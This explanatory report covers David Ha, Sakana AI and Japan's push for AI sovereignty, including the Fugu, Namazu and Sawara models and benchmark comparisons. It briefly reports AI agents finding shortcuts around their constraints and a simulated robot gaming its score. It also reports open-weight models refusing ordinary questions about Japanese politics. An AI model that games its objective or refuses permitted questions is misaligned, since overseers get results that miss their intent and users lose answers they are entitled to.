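# David Ha on Japan's AI ecosystem and Sakana AI's role in it

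## David Ha, Sakana AI and the case for building AI in Tokyo

David Ha is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models and builds AI systems for Japanese firms and public bodies. A Canadian born in Hong Kong, he studied engineering at the University of Toronto and then traded derivatives for Goldman Sachs in Tokyo, where he expected to stay for two years. He said in a 2024 Lux Capital podcast, *How an anonymous blog ... led to Japan's national AI champion*, that he spent his lunch breaks reading about machine learning in a library above the trading floor and posted interactive experiments on an anonymous blog. Researchers at Google noticed his work, and in 2016 he joined Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups. He moved back to Japan in 2018 to start its Tokyo team, and later worked there briefly as a contractor for Stability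 AI, a British start-up.

Ha founded Sakana AI in 2023 with Llion Jones and Ren Ito. Jones, a colleague from Google, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Ito is a former diplomat who had run the European arm of Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, and worked at Stability AI. *Sakana* means fish, and the logo shows a school of fish with one red fish swimming away from it. When Sakana AI announced its first funding, it explained that the logo reflects the founders' wish to borrow ideas from evolution and collective behaviour and to avoid doing what everyone else was doing. The founding team had nine members. By September 2025 the company had more than 100 people, including contractors, and was valued at more than US$1 billion, according to The Star's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*, which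 carried an interview Ha gave to the news agency AFP.

Several terms recur when Ha talks about Japan. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models available at the time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Pre-training* is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Post-training* comes afterwards and shapes an existing model's behaviour, skills and style.

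### Ha's reasons for Tokyo

Ha has given two different accounts of why he built the company in Japan. In the 2024 podcast, his reasons were personal and competitive. He loved Tokyo, especially the sushi, and he and his co-founders already thought of it as home. When they compared it with the San Francisco Bay Area, he estimated they would have faced about 200 competitors there, full of people with his own background. Tokyo was less crowded, and he liked its mix of bankers, chefs and artists. He also recalled that the time difference had kept him out of many Google meetings and given him hours for his own ideas.

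Two years later, Ha emphasised Japan itself. He told Tim Romero in June 2026 on *Disrupting Japan*, a podcast about Japanese start-ups, that he and his co-founders had set up the company "to develop AI technology for Japan". He contrasted this with the many founders in Japan who want to go international straight away. He described this as his own motive, since each of the three founders had a different one.

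Ito's emphasis differs. In *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), he described the goal as a company with world-class technology that "just happens to be in Japan", rather than one focused only on Japanese language and Japanese problems. The two aims are compatible, but a company that builds for Japan succeeds if Japanese users are better off with its products than with foreign ones, while one that happens to be in Japan has to hold its own against OpenAI and Google.

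Ha told Romero that many of Sakana AI's first employees were people he had worked with at Google, Goldman Sachs and other companies in Japan. He said he was glad to recruit Ito because two foreigners alone could not start what they hoped would be Japan's frontier AI company.

The first money came mostly from California. Venture capital firms began contacting Ha and Jones after they announced the company, but Ha preferred to go straight to Silicon Valley, where he found it easier to raise a large sum. Lux Capital led a $30 million seed round, with strong backing from Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Ha said leading American firms like to take nearly all of a seed round because a company's shares are cheapest then. The founders still reserved part of the round for the Japanese groups NTT, Sony and KDDI. Romero described the next stage of funding, which he put at about $200 million,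 as a return to Japanese investors. That is roughly right, although a 2024 round of more than $100 million also included the American chipmaker Nvidia.

Just after that round, in September 2024, Ha told Bloomberg TV that a strong economy like Japan would want to advance its own AI ecosystem, and that "we want to be part of that". The Japan Times, which carried the interview, linked the interest in Sakana to rising tension between the United States and China. Ha's remark is an argument for Tokyo based on the demand he expected in Japan for such a company, not on whether the company can keep up.

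### Who calls Japan a hub

Sakana's investors come closest to describing Japan as a third centre of AI, alongside the United States and China. They own part of the company, so they gain if others believe this. Lux Capital's *Our Investment in Japan's Sakana AI* predicted that Japan would become "a pivotal hub in a new global axis of AI". Grace Isford, a partner at the firm, compared Sakana to a DeepMind for Asia, referring to Google's London AI laboratory. *Our Investment in Sakana AI*, from NEA, another American venture firm, listed Japan's need for a credible AI ecosystem of its own among the company's founding premises.

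Ito was more tentative. He observed that AI companies had begun to cluster in London, Paris and Toronto, and wondered whether Tokyo could become another such place. Tokyo would then be one of several AI centres outside the American West Coast, which is much less than a third pole. Ha does not call Japan a third hub in the 2024 podcast, the AFP interview or his opening talk at a company symposium in October 2026. In the talk, which Sakana AI (2026) published as an edited transcript, he asked how Japan could compete with the rest of the world at all.

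Sakana AI has come closest to making the third-hub claim in its unsigned June 2026 announcement of its Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Lab. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to improve the process that produces AI, so that each generation helps build the next. In the announcement, the company distinguishes Japan from "the two countries currently sprinting on raw scale" and presents Tokyo's limited compute as a reason to put the lab there.

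The combined argument from Ha and Sakana AI is that a newcomer cannot win by building ever larger models. Japan has talent and customers, but less compute and energy than the leaders. In their view, this scarcity pushes researchers towards efficient methods, which will suit all the other countries that cannot match American or Chinese spending.

### Competing without scale

Ha told AFP that everyone in AI was collecting the world's data, "building a gigantic model, sucking up all this energy". He said a new company's chance of success was "actually quite low, especially in Japan", where, according to the article, the resources to run power-hungry data centres are scarce. In context, he seems to be giving a reason not to imitate OpenAI rather than admitting that Sakana will probably fail. He also said that Japan posed many business challenges.

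In his October talk, he added a financial reason. He considers foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, to be among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. If a model loses most of its value as soon as a better one appears, a company that can afford only one very large training run takes a serious risk, while a richer one can train again.

Ha's case against scale holds for the race to build the largest models but is much weaker for smaller ones. Takuya Akiba, Sakana's chief scientist, told the same symposium that data, training recipes and software had become easier to obtain and that building models was getting cheaper. Sakana now plans to pre-train its own models.

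### Talent, customers and electricity

Sakana's hiring is the best evidence that researchers will work in Tokyo. Ha said in 2024 that recruiting was easier than he had expected. Ito recalled that foreign investors had worried about recruiting, but that excellent researchers had come from abroad. However, Sakana is a small laboratory with a celebrated founder, and some of its hires were old colleagues, so its success does not show that Japan has a large supply of researchers. Ito conceded that talent remained overwhelmingly concentrated in Silicon Valley and that researchers in Japan still had room to improve. The business school IMD ranked Japan 35th in its 2025 table of national competitiveness, and its researchers pointed to weak entrepreneurship and to labour shortages in an ageing population. That ranking is discouraging, but it covers whole economies, so it bears on AI only indirectly.

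Customers are easier to find. Contrary Research's *Sakana AI* put Japan's AI market at $8.9 billion in 2024 and projected $27.9 billion by 2029, or growth of about 26% a year. The forecast comes from an investor's research arm and covers AI spending in general, so it includes purchases that don't help anyone build AI in Tokyo, such as a Japanese bank buying an American model.

Japan is putting tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to the AFP article. But Romero noted that AI start-ups took more than 60% of the world's venture investment in 2025 while attention stayed on the United States and China. Sakana, without giving a figure, describes Japan's compute as large by global standards but modest next to that of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. Energy is a firmer constraint, since Japan imports almost all of it.

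Sakana's actions don't entirely fit this picture. The Japan Times reported in April 2024 that Sakana, which then had ten employees, had won a government grant of supercomputer time. Later that year Ha said the company would work with Nvidia on data centres and other AI infrastructure in Japan. Both moves were sensible, but they suggest that Sakana, like other AI companies, would rather have more compute than less, and that it treats scarcity as a condition to manage as well as a source of good ideas.

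### What the walker shows

Ha bases his case mainly on his belief that "intelligence emerges from constraints". He told the symposium that modern AI grows through abundance, whereas biological intelligence came out of scarcity, because evolution favours creatures that do more with less. He illustrated this with an experiment from more than ten years ago, when he was working through OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing learning programs. In one task, a program has to make a two-legged robot walk across a landscape.

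Ha trained a neural network to control the robot and limited the size of the robot's body and the energy it could use. (In the Japanese transcript from Sakana AI (2026), he asked for both to be as small as possible.) Under these limits, the program found a small walker that moved like an insect. With no limits, it found a giant robot with no brain that simply fell over toward the exit. Ha concluded that AI needs constraints if it is to have a brain.

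The program's objective explains the result. Suppose it chooses a body *b* and a controller *c* to maximize a score *R*(*b*, *c*) that depends on reaching the far side. If *b* can be anything, the easiest solution is a body so tall that it covers the distance by falling over, and *c* hardly matters. Capping the body's size rules out that solution, so the program has to find a controller that can walk.

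The giant succeeded by the measure it was given, though. A cap only removes options, so it can't raise the best possible score. Ha prefers the insect because he wanted a robot that walks, which the original score did not capture. His limits brought the task closer to what he intended. Sakana has since met the same problem in setting goals for AI systems. The RSI Lab announcement mentions agents that find shortcuts around the constraints they were given.

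Ha's story does not show that a laboratory does better research on a small budget. A research budget limits how many combinations of *b* and *c* the program can try, whereas Ha, by his account, changed only which combinations were allowed. The tighter design may well need a longer search, since walking is harder to discover than falling. Evolution, in AI companies' terms, was also a vast search for small models. Each animal had to get by on little food, but evolution tried out enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

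The example better supports a claim about products. If a model must run on a phone or on a bank's own servers, its design is limited, as the walker's was, and engineers have to find something that works within that limit. Sakana's Tiny Sparrow, a Japanese chatbot that runs offline, is one such model.

Ha's remarks from 2024 support the claim about budgets better than the walker does. He asked his interviewer to imagine that Sakana had spent its whole seed round on three years of rented computing power. Every idle minute would then have felt like waste, and the researchers would have looked for projects big enough to fill the machines. So he bought a few workstations with two graphics processors (GPUs) each and told the researchers to experiment on those. His example makes it clear how the computing power a laboratory has already paid for influences which questions its researchers ask. His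 own career fits the pattern, since he was working on a laptop in a library, could not beat the best image-recognition systems and had to look for something new. But this is only one career, and interviews like his leave out the many people who had only a laptop and discovered nothing.

### Can richer laboratories do the same?

Even if scarcity produces better methods, Japan gains a lasting advantage only if richer rivals are slow to use them. Akiba said progress is the product of compute and research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development. Much of the rest went into trial and error, so he called language model development "a research competition".

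Even under his formula, a small laboratory would struggle to keep up with a much larger one. To match a rival with 20 times its compute, Sakana would have to learn 20 times as much from each experiment, which is a lot to ask of even a very good team. If the rival then read Sakana's papers and adopted its methods, it would regain its 20-fold lead. The Epoch estimate also suggests an advantage for laboratories with more compute, because a laboratory that spends most of its compute on experiments can use extra compute to run more of them. Akiba agreed that the competition was about using more and more GPUs, calling that "100% true".

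Sakana's work is also easy to copy. The company promises to publish openly, including negative results, and Ito said it was more than willing to give its work to the public right away. He said Sakana aims to start on new ideas about six months before everyone else, not three years. Akiba noted that many groups followed after Sakana published the AI Scientist, its system for automating research, in 2024. The richest laboratories are already working on self-improving AI, and nearly all frontier work on it takes place inside the world's two largest compute clusters, according to the RSI Lab announcement.

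Ha's answer is that large organisations are slow to change direction. He compared Google, with its 100,000 employees, to an aircraft carrier, though he added that he was still rooting for it. He also thinks that researchers trained to chase high scores on standard tests will overlook odd ideas, however much compute they have. Both points are plausible, and both would give Sakana a lead that it has to keep renewing. Japan would also not be the only country to benefit from scarcity. When his 2024 interviewer suggested that American limits on chip exports might push China towards more efficient methods, Ha agreed completely. By his reasoning, China is under the same pressure as Japan, even though it is supposedly one of the two countries racing to scale up AI.

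### Methods for other countries

The hope that such methods will spread to other countries comes mainly from the RSI Lab announcement. Sakana wants self-improving systems whose gains build up on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". The path it sketches starts with models designed to act as agents, moves through automated research and AI that rewrites its own foundations, and ends with countries that could never compete on computing power building the AI they need. This argument holds even if others copy the methods, because a method that needs little compute is just as useful in Indonesia or Brazil if Google also uses it.

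The company cites earlier projects as evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, more than doubled its starting score on a software engineering test, a gain of 30 percentage points. ShinkaEvolve, a program in which language models write and improve other programs, needed only 150 candidate solutions to solve complex optimisation problems. ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest against 804 human entrants.

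These are real achievements, but they are uneven evidence that Sakana's methods need little compute. Sakana writes that ALE-Agent relied on "massive inference-time scaling", meaning it used a lot of compute while working on a problem. A little further on, the company credits the win to lessons from failure and denies that it came from "burning more inference". The figure of 150 samples doesn't include the compute used to pre-train the language models that wrote them. Akiba said this whole line of work assumes that strong models exist and finds interesting ways to use them, and that the AI his team uses in its research is probably not Sakana's own.

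So the efficiency is real in the part Sakana built, but that part depends on someone else's very large training run. ShinkaEvolve is open source, so a laboratory in any country can use it, but the laboratory will still need a strong language model to go with it. Ha told AFP that many countries are debating whether to take one from China or from the United States.

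## What Ha means by AI sovereignty for Japan

For Ha, AI sovereignty means, in effect, that Japan can build AI systems, adapt foreign ones to its needs, and keep them all running if a foreign company or government withdraws its support. It doesn't require Japan to give up foreign technology. Ha told TechCrunch in November 2026 that "Japan will continue to use U.S. systems, but it also wants domestic alternatives", as Faisal reported in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (2026). He also acknowledged that a Japanese foundation model would not fully end the country's reliance on foreign AI.

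AI sovereignty is also different from keeping data in Japan, although the two are related. The researcher Eiji Fujiyoshi traces sovereign AI to data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data. Suppose a hospital in Osaka keeps its patient records on Japanese servers and analyses them with an American model running in a Tokyo data centre. The records never leave the country, but the hospital still loses its AI if the American company ends the service. The hospital may not fully control the records either. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, points to the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

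### Bargaining chips and off switches

Ha made a political case for Japanese AI at a Tokyo news conference in May 2025. As American foreign policy became more centred on the United States, he said, AI services could serve as "a bargaining chip for countries", The Japan Times reported. He argued that Japan should be able to produce the AI systems it needed for defence and cybersecurity because AI was becoming a core part of both. He was worried about leverage. A government that can cut off an ally's AI may gain an advantage in negotiations over tariffs or military bases without ever doing so, because the ally knows it could.

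By September he was describing a simpler danger. In the AFP interview, which The Standard in Hong Kong also carried, he said one could imagine that "a certain provider might turn off their models". This could happen without a hostile government, for example if a company decided that Japan was no longer worth serving. In May he had called for Japanese capability in two sensitive fields, but the remedy he now pointed to was Sakana's practice of combining several systems. He said these could in theory "continue to operate" after losing one, "with slightly lower performance at the beginning".

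### The June 2026 restriction

Nine months later, a provider did turn off its models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert recorded that, according to Anthropic, the government linked the order, an export control directive, to national security. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June.

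The episode supports Ha's September warning better than his May one. Access did disappear overnight because of a decision in Washington. But the order did not single out Japan, American customers lost the models too, and nothing suggests the US government wanted a concession from Tokyo in return. The order covered only two models, so Japanese users could still turn to others.

Japan's immediate response seems to have been mild. According to a table on Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site, the Finance Ministry formally asked the United States to explain the controls, though a single table entry is weak evidence. The same site reports that a 19 June draft of Japan's new AI plan named Claude Mythos as a cybersecurity risk. Japanese officials were therefore worried about what attackers could do with such a model while they were losing access to it themselves.

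The finished plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, gives the government's own definition of "AI Sovereignty" and commits it to an open form with two parts. The first is strategic autonomy, which means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company and keeping AI systems running through a disruption. The second is strategic indispensability, which means ensuring that other countries need what Japan supplies, such as semiconductor materials and equipment. The government cites its own AI service, GENAI, as an example of sovereignty in practice, because officials can choose among models without relying too heavily on one supplier. According to the plan, 180,000 government employees use AI.

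Ha and the government agree on the main point, that Japan should be able to switch suppliers rather than try to make everything itself. The government's version covers the whole supply chain, "from minerals to software", whereas Ha talks mostly about models. Indispensability also gives Japan bargaining power, which addresses Ha's May 2025 worry more directly than his own remedies do.

Hiroki Habuka, a senior policy fellow on AI in the Cabinet Office, discussed the official definition on *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. By this account, the definition shifted after the June restriction. But some of the change had begun earlier. In May, the AI and web3 Subcommittee, a group of Japanese politicians, had published *AI White Paper 2.0*, with a chapter headed 'From "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty"'. The June restriction probably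 made the idea more urgent.

### Three pillars

In his symposium talk on 26 October 2026, Ha divided Japan's AI sovereignty into three pillars, according to Sakana AI's transcript. Pre-training lets Japan create the technology from scratch. Post-training aligns a model with Japanese values. Orchestration uses one system to divide a task among several models and combine their work, which gets more out of the world's frontier models and Sakana's own.

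Sakana has a product or a plan for each. Fugu does the orchestration. Namazu is a family of open-weight models that Sakana has trained further for Japanese users. The original models come from other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sawara is the provisional name for the language models that Sakana will pre-train itself.

The pillars protect against different problems. Orchestration helps when a supplier disappears, and post-training helps when a model works but doesn't suit Japan. Pre-training matters most if Japan can no longer get good base models from anyone else, or can't trust the ones it gets. Pre-training is usually the most expensive pillar, and Sakana left it until last. Ha told TechCrunch that it was the only thing his company still lacked to be "full-stack", or in control of every layer of its products, though he apparently doesn't count chips as one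 of those layers.

### How Fugu assigns work

Developers use Fugu as they would any other model, sending a request to one address and getting one answer back. The request goes to a language model trained to manage other models, which Sakana AI described as small when it invited beta testers. According to *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's launch announcement of June 2026, Fugu answers the request itself or, if the task is too hard, selects a team from a pool of models. It then splits up the work, for example by giving the planning to one model and the execution to another, and sets how they will communicate. It can also call another copy of itself. It then checks the models' results and combines them into a single answer.

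Fugu learned in training which model should do what, rather than following rules written by Sakana. The training used methods from two earlier Sakana research projects, Trinity and the Conductor. The standard version is meant for quick everyday work and lets customers exclude models, which is useful for a company that is not allowed to send its data to certain suppliers. Fugu Ultra is slower and uses a larger pool of models for difficult problems.

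Most of the ability in that pool comes from other companies' models. The most important are probably Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sakana compares Fugu with. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, were not in the pool because the public couldn't use them. At launch, Sakana planned to add open models and more of its own. Ha has since said, in Sakana AI's announcement of a collaboration with Nvidia, that the next generation of Fugu will include open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. This would make Fugu harder to disrupt, since a supplier can't switch off a model that Sakana has already downloaded.

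Sakana reported that Fugu Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on tests of engineering, science and reasoning. Sakana ran Fugu's tests itself and took the other models' scores from their developers. Where both Anthropic models had a score on the same test, Sakana used the higher one, which made the comparison harder for Fugu. But developers test their models under different conditions, so small differences between the scores mean little. Fugu Ultra can also call several models for one answer, so it may use much more compute than the single models it was compared with.

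The users' reports are harder to interpret. Nearly 500 people tried Fugu before its release, and one software engineer said Fugu Ultra found more than 20 issues in a code review where other tools found about three. That is impressive if the 20 were real bugs, but the engineer did not say how many were.

Outside assessments added little to these figures. Asia Times repeated Sakana's claims. Andrew Capistrano, a geopolitical risk consultant, took Fugu seriously as a strategy in *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, which he wrote for the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank. But he said Fugu's performance would need independent validation.

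### Why train a model that will soon lose its value?

Sakana's decision to pre-train Sawara seems at odds with Ha's view that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. Ha discussed both in a CNBC interview on 30 November, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). He said Sakana had made a strategic choice three years earlier not to spend its money on training large foundation models. Training one from scratch had since become practical, he said, and advances in AI could lower the cost further.

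The two views are consistent if the cost of training has fallen far enough. If a model costs *C* to train and stays competitive for *T* years, keeping a competitive model costs about *C*/*T* a year. Fast depreciation means that *T* is short. If *T* is one year, a hypothetical $100 million model costs $100 million a year to keep current, while a $10 million model costs $10 million. But training also gets cheaper for Sakana's rivals, and if they use the savings to release better models more often, *T* gets even shorter.

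Sawara is also partly insurance for a country worried about being cut off from better models. Few customers will pay for last year's model when a better one is available, but last year's model becomes valuable again if the better one becomes unavailable. Sawara still needs updating, because a model that falls too far behind won't be much use even in an emergency.

Sakana's own reasons are mostly about control. Building Sawara from scratch lets the company choose the training data and methods, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). Ha told TechCrunch that open-weight models tend to reflect their makers' biases and sometimes won't answer questions about Japan or its politics. He added that government customers often want to audit a model's training data, customise the model and run it on their own premises. His long-term aim is to help Japanese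 manufacturers compete, but he sees a more immediate need in security. Stenlund's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (2026) also lists reducing dependence on foreign technology in cybersecurity and defence among the project's goals.

The audit is the strongest of these reasons. Sakana can already correct some bias and refusals through post-training, and any customer with enough computers can run an open-weight model on its own premises. But developers of such models usually publish the parameters without the full training data, so Sakana can't show a ministry exactly what they were trained on, as it could with Sawara.

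Sawara is still a plan. Ha said that training would begin in November 2026. If all goes well, Sakana will release the first model, Sawara Small, in spring 2027, mainly for customers who want to run it on their own premises. A larger model would follow later that year. The company has not disclosed the models' size or design, and there are no test results yet.

### If American providers cut Japan off

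Suppose first that a single American company, say OpenAI, stops serving Japan. Fugu would send OpenAI's share of the work to the other models in its pool. On tasks where OpenAI's model had been the best choice, Fugu would use the second best, often with little loss. Namazu would keep working because Sakana already has its weights. (If the company were Meta, the existing Namazu models would still run, but Sakana might not get Meta's next models to build on.) Sawara would be unaffected, but it can't help anyone until it is released.

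Ha's reply to AFP fits this case best, and Sakana makes the same promise for Fugu, which it says "dynamically routes around the disruption". The June restriction did not test that promise, because neither of the banned models was in Fugu's pool. Sakana went further in the launch announcement and advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". That claim is too strong, because the US government could restrict the American models in the pool just as it restricted Fable 5. Fugu offers a way to cope with such a restriction.

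Using several American providers protects Japan well when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of three companies had a 5% chance of leaving Japan in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all three leaving that year would be 1 in 8,000. But a single order from Washington could remove all three, so the risk of losing them together depends mainly on how likely that order is. It is probably unlikely, since American companies would lose a rich market and the government would anger an ally. Still, the June directive applied to foreigners of every nationality, and a similar order covering more models would cut Japan off from all the American providers at once.

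Fugu would then have to rely on open-weight models, Sakana's own models, and whatever Chinese services its customers were willing to use. It would probably keep working, but "slightly lower performance" would be optimistic for the hardest tasks, where the American models are likely to matter most. Ha's phrase "at the beginning" also implies that performance would recover. That is plausible if one supplier leaves and Fugu can learn to use the others better. But if all the best suppliers leave, Fugu could just as easily fall further behind the new models they release elsewhere.

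The cut-off would not immediately affect Namazu. Over the following years, though, Sakana would need new base models for it, whether from China, another country that publishes good ones, or its own pre-training. Sawara would matter most then, because it could serve as the base for new versions of Namazu and as a member of Fugu's pool. But a small model designed for a customer's own servers would not replace a frontier model, so a lot would depend on the larger Sawara and on whether Sakana could keep training successors.

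### The parts that still come from abroad

The main objection to Sakana's version of sovereignty is that the company would still depend on foreign technology at every stage. Fugu needs foreign models, Namazu needs foreign weights, and Sawara will need foreign chips. Sota Omura, Sakana's head of product development, granted part of this in Sakana AI's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use*. He said that the companies behind excellent models support Sakana's own products, and that he is concerned about relying too much on any one of them.

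theCUBE Research is more sceptical and calls Japan's position "sovereignty with an asterisk". The asterisk is for Nvidia, which is supplying about 27,500 of its Rubin processors for Japan's national computing project and is also an investor in Sakana. Ha's reply about mixed systems is a reasonable answer for models, but it doesn't help with chips, since no amount of orchestration will produce a processor.

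Losing access to chips would hurt Japan more slowly than losing access to American models. An American company can switch off a model overnight, but processors already in Japan would keep working after an export ban as long as their owners could maintain them. Japan could run its existing models for years while it looked for other suppliers. The ban would do the most harm to pre-training, because Sakana would struggle to train each new Sawara on ageing machines while its foreign rivals bought new ones.

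Capistrano accepts much of the objection but thinks partial independence is worth having. He argues that countries like Japan can gain real autonomy by controlling the systems that select, check and replace models, without owning every layer beneath them. He concedes that orchestration only reduces exposure to the loss of any single model, and that a country without advanced compute may struggle to train or run the most capable systems. His argument works best when several good suppliers are still willing to sell to Japan. If they aren't, Japan's best protection may be the indispensability in the government's plan, because cutting off a country that supplies materials and equipment for making chips would also hurt whoever did it.

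## Models adapted to Japanese language and institutions

A "Japanese model" might offer fluent Japanese, knowledge of Japanese law and institutions, or answers that fit Japanese values, and it can be good at one of these and poor at another. Suppose a widow in Nagoya asks her bank's chatbot how much tax her family will owe on her husband's estate. She needs a reply in natural, suitably polite Japanese that applies the inheritance tax rules in force that year. A fluent model can still get those rules wrong. If she then asks whether her eldest son should get the house or share it with his sisters, the answer will depend partly on values.

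### What Ha and Sakana say they improve

Ha talks mostly about values, both when he describes post-training and when he complains about foreign open-weight models. (The phrase "Japanese sensibilities", which appears in the notes to Romero's podcast, is the host's.)

Sakana AI launched its Namazu model in March 2026 inside its chatbot, Sakana Chat. In August it began selling a newer version that other companies can build into their own software. When it announced that version, Sakana AI wrote that it had used in-house data to adapt the model to the Japanese language and Japanese business, and had tuned it to refuse less and show less bias.

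The claim about fluency is plausible. Sakana AI argues that widely used translation tools often get the grammar right but miss business honorifics, slang and tone, so an email to a client can sound too familiar. The company reports that Namazu scored higher than its base model on an in-house translation test. Namazu also scored higher on JFBench, a test from the Japanese company Preferred Networks that measures how well a model follows instructions in Japanese.

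Sakana reports that Namazu scored 56.3% on FairPoliticsQA, up from 34.1% for the base model. Sakana wrote the test, which measures whether answers avoid favouring any one country's values, so a higher score doesn't show that the model reflects Japanese values. For example, a neutral answer about the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, would set out both positions, while an answer that followed the Japanese government's view would deny that a territorial dispute exists. Sakana also treats the higher score as a sign that Namazu draws on more knowledge of Japan, but a model can become more even-handed without learning any new facts.

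Some of the bias probably came from the base model. Sakana built this version of Namazu on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so part of the post-training may just be correcting problems that another base model would not have had.

Customers pay nothing extra for the adaptation. OpenRouter's *Sakana Namazu* (2026), a listing on its AI model marketplace, gives the same price that Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. The listing also warns that Sakana may train on customers' inputs unless they opt out, and does not guarantee that all processing takes place in Japan. Customers who choose Namazu to keep their data in the country should check the terms first.

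### From merging models to training them further

Sakana's early Japanese models took much less training. In 2024 it developed Evolutionary Model Merge, which, as JST describes it, uses evolutionary techniques to combine open-source models. Suppose one model is good at Japanese, another is good at mathematics, and the two share the same design. The simplest merge is a weighted average of their parameters:

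θ = λθ_J + (1 − λ)θ_M

Here θ_J and θ_M are the parameters of the Japanese and mathematics models, and λ sets the mix. An evolutionary search tests many mixes, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. Sacra's *Sakana's Model Merge for Regional Markets* names EvoLLM-JP and EvoVLM-JP as products of this work and notes that merging avoids the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that developers usually need to add a language through pre-training.

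Merging fits Ha's preference for doing more with less, but it mostly recombines what the original models have learned. If neither model has learned this year's tax rules, changing the mixing weight λ won't add them.

Namazu Small, which Sakana released on 25 November 2026, involved much more training. Sakana started from the 30-billion-parameter base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Nvidia had pre-trained it on 25 trillion tokens, the last 1.5 trillion from higher-quality text, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Sakana continued the pre-training on new text, then post-trained the model to reason step by step, search the web and answer from long documents. The work drew on research supported by GENIAC, a government programme for domestic AI.

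The base model already had some ability in Japanese, since Nvidia lists Japanese among the languages its own finished version supports. Sakana probably added little training data compared with Nvidia's 25 trillion tokens. If it had added 100 billion tokens, for example, that would be 0.4% as much.

Sakana AI compared Namazu Small with Nvidia's finished versions of Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, which is four times larger. The averages below are simple means of the scores it published.

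| | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 120 billion | 30 billion |
| All 25 tests | 50.2 | 56.2 | **60.1** |
| Web search (9 tests) | 49.3 | 54.6 | **59.9** |
| Using documents and following instructions (8 tests) | 53.9 | 56.4 | **67.1** |
| Knowledge (8 tests) | 47.6 | **57.8** | 53.2 |
| LLM-jp LongBench (long Japanese documents) | 67.0 | 60.0 | **86.0** |
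| lawqa_jp (Japanese law) | 42.1 | **63.6** | 52.1 |
| Japanese SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 9.2 | **24.9** | 8.0 |

Namazu Small had the highest average score, which is impressive for its size. But it beat Super on only 13 of the 25 tests, and a few very large wins raised its average. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, it scored 73.5 to Super's 36.1. Super won seven of the eight knowledge tests.

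Namazu Small and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano share a base model, so they differ mainly because of what each company did afterwards. Sakana's training was very effective at getting the model to keep searching and to stick to the documents it was given, but it helped much less with recall. On Japanese SimpleQA, Namazu Small did slightly worse than Nemotron, and Sakana acknowledges that performance on knowledge tasks "did not improve much".

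This is roughly what one would expect, because a model picks up most of its facts in pre-training and a larger model can store more of them. Sakana's training added ten points on Japanese law, so adapting a foreign base model can give it some knowledge of Japan. But Super still scored more than 11 points higher on that test without Sakana's training.

How much this matters depends on the task. A company that wants answers from its own contracts can give them to Namazu Small, whose main strength is reading long documents. The widow in Nagoya would be safer if the chatbot looked up the tax rules instead of relying on its training.

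### How much foreign models know about Japanese finance

Tax law is a good test of local knowledge because it differs between countries and changes often. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) draws 321 questions from six Japanese financial examinations held between May and August 2026. Candidates take these exams to qualify as accountants, tax accountants, financial planners, bank counter staff or bookkeepers. Of the questions, 193 are multiple-choice, and the rest require figures, completed forms or essays. One question asks for each heir's inheritance tax and includes diagrams of the land.

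The answers to new exams are less likely to be in a model's training data, although most of the developers don't say when that data ends. The researchers, all at Sakana, tested 12 models, first without tools and then with web access and a terminal for running calculations. They ran each model three times and gave each exam equal weight.

| Model | Weights | From memory | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
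| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 79.9 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | Open | 62.5 | 85.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 62.1 | 86.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 59.1 | 74.7 |
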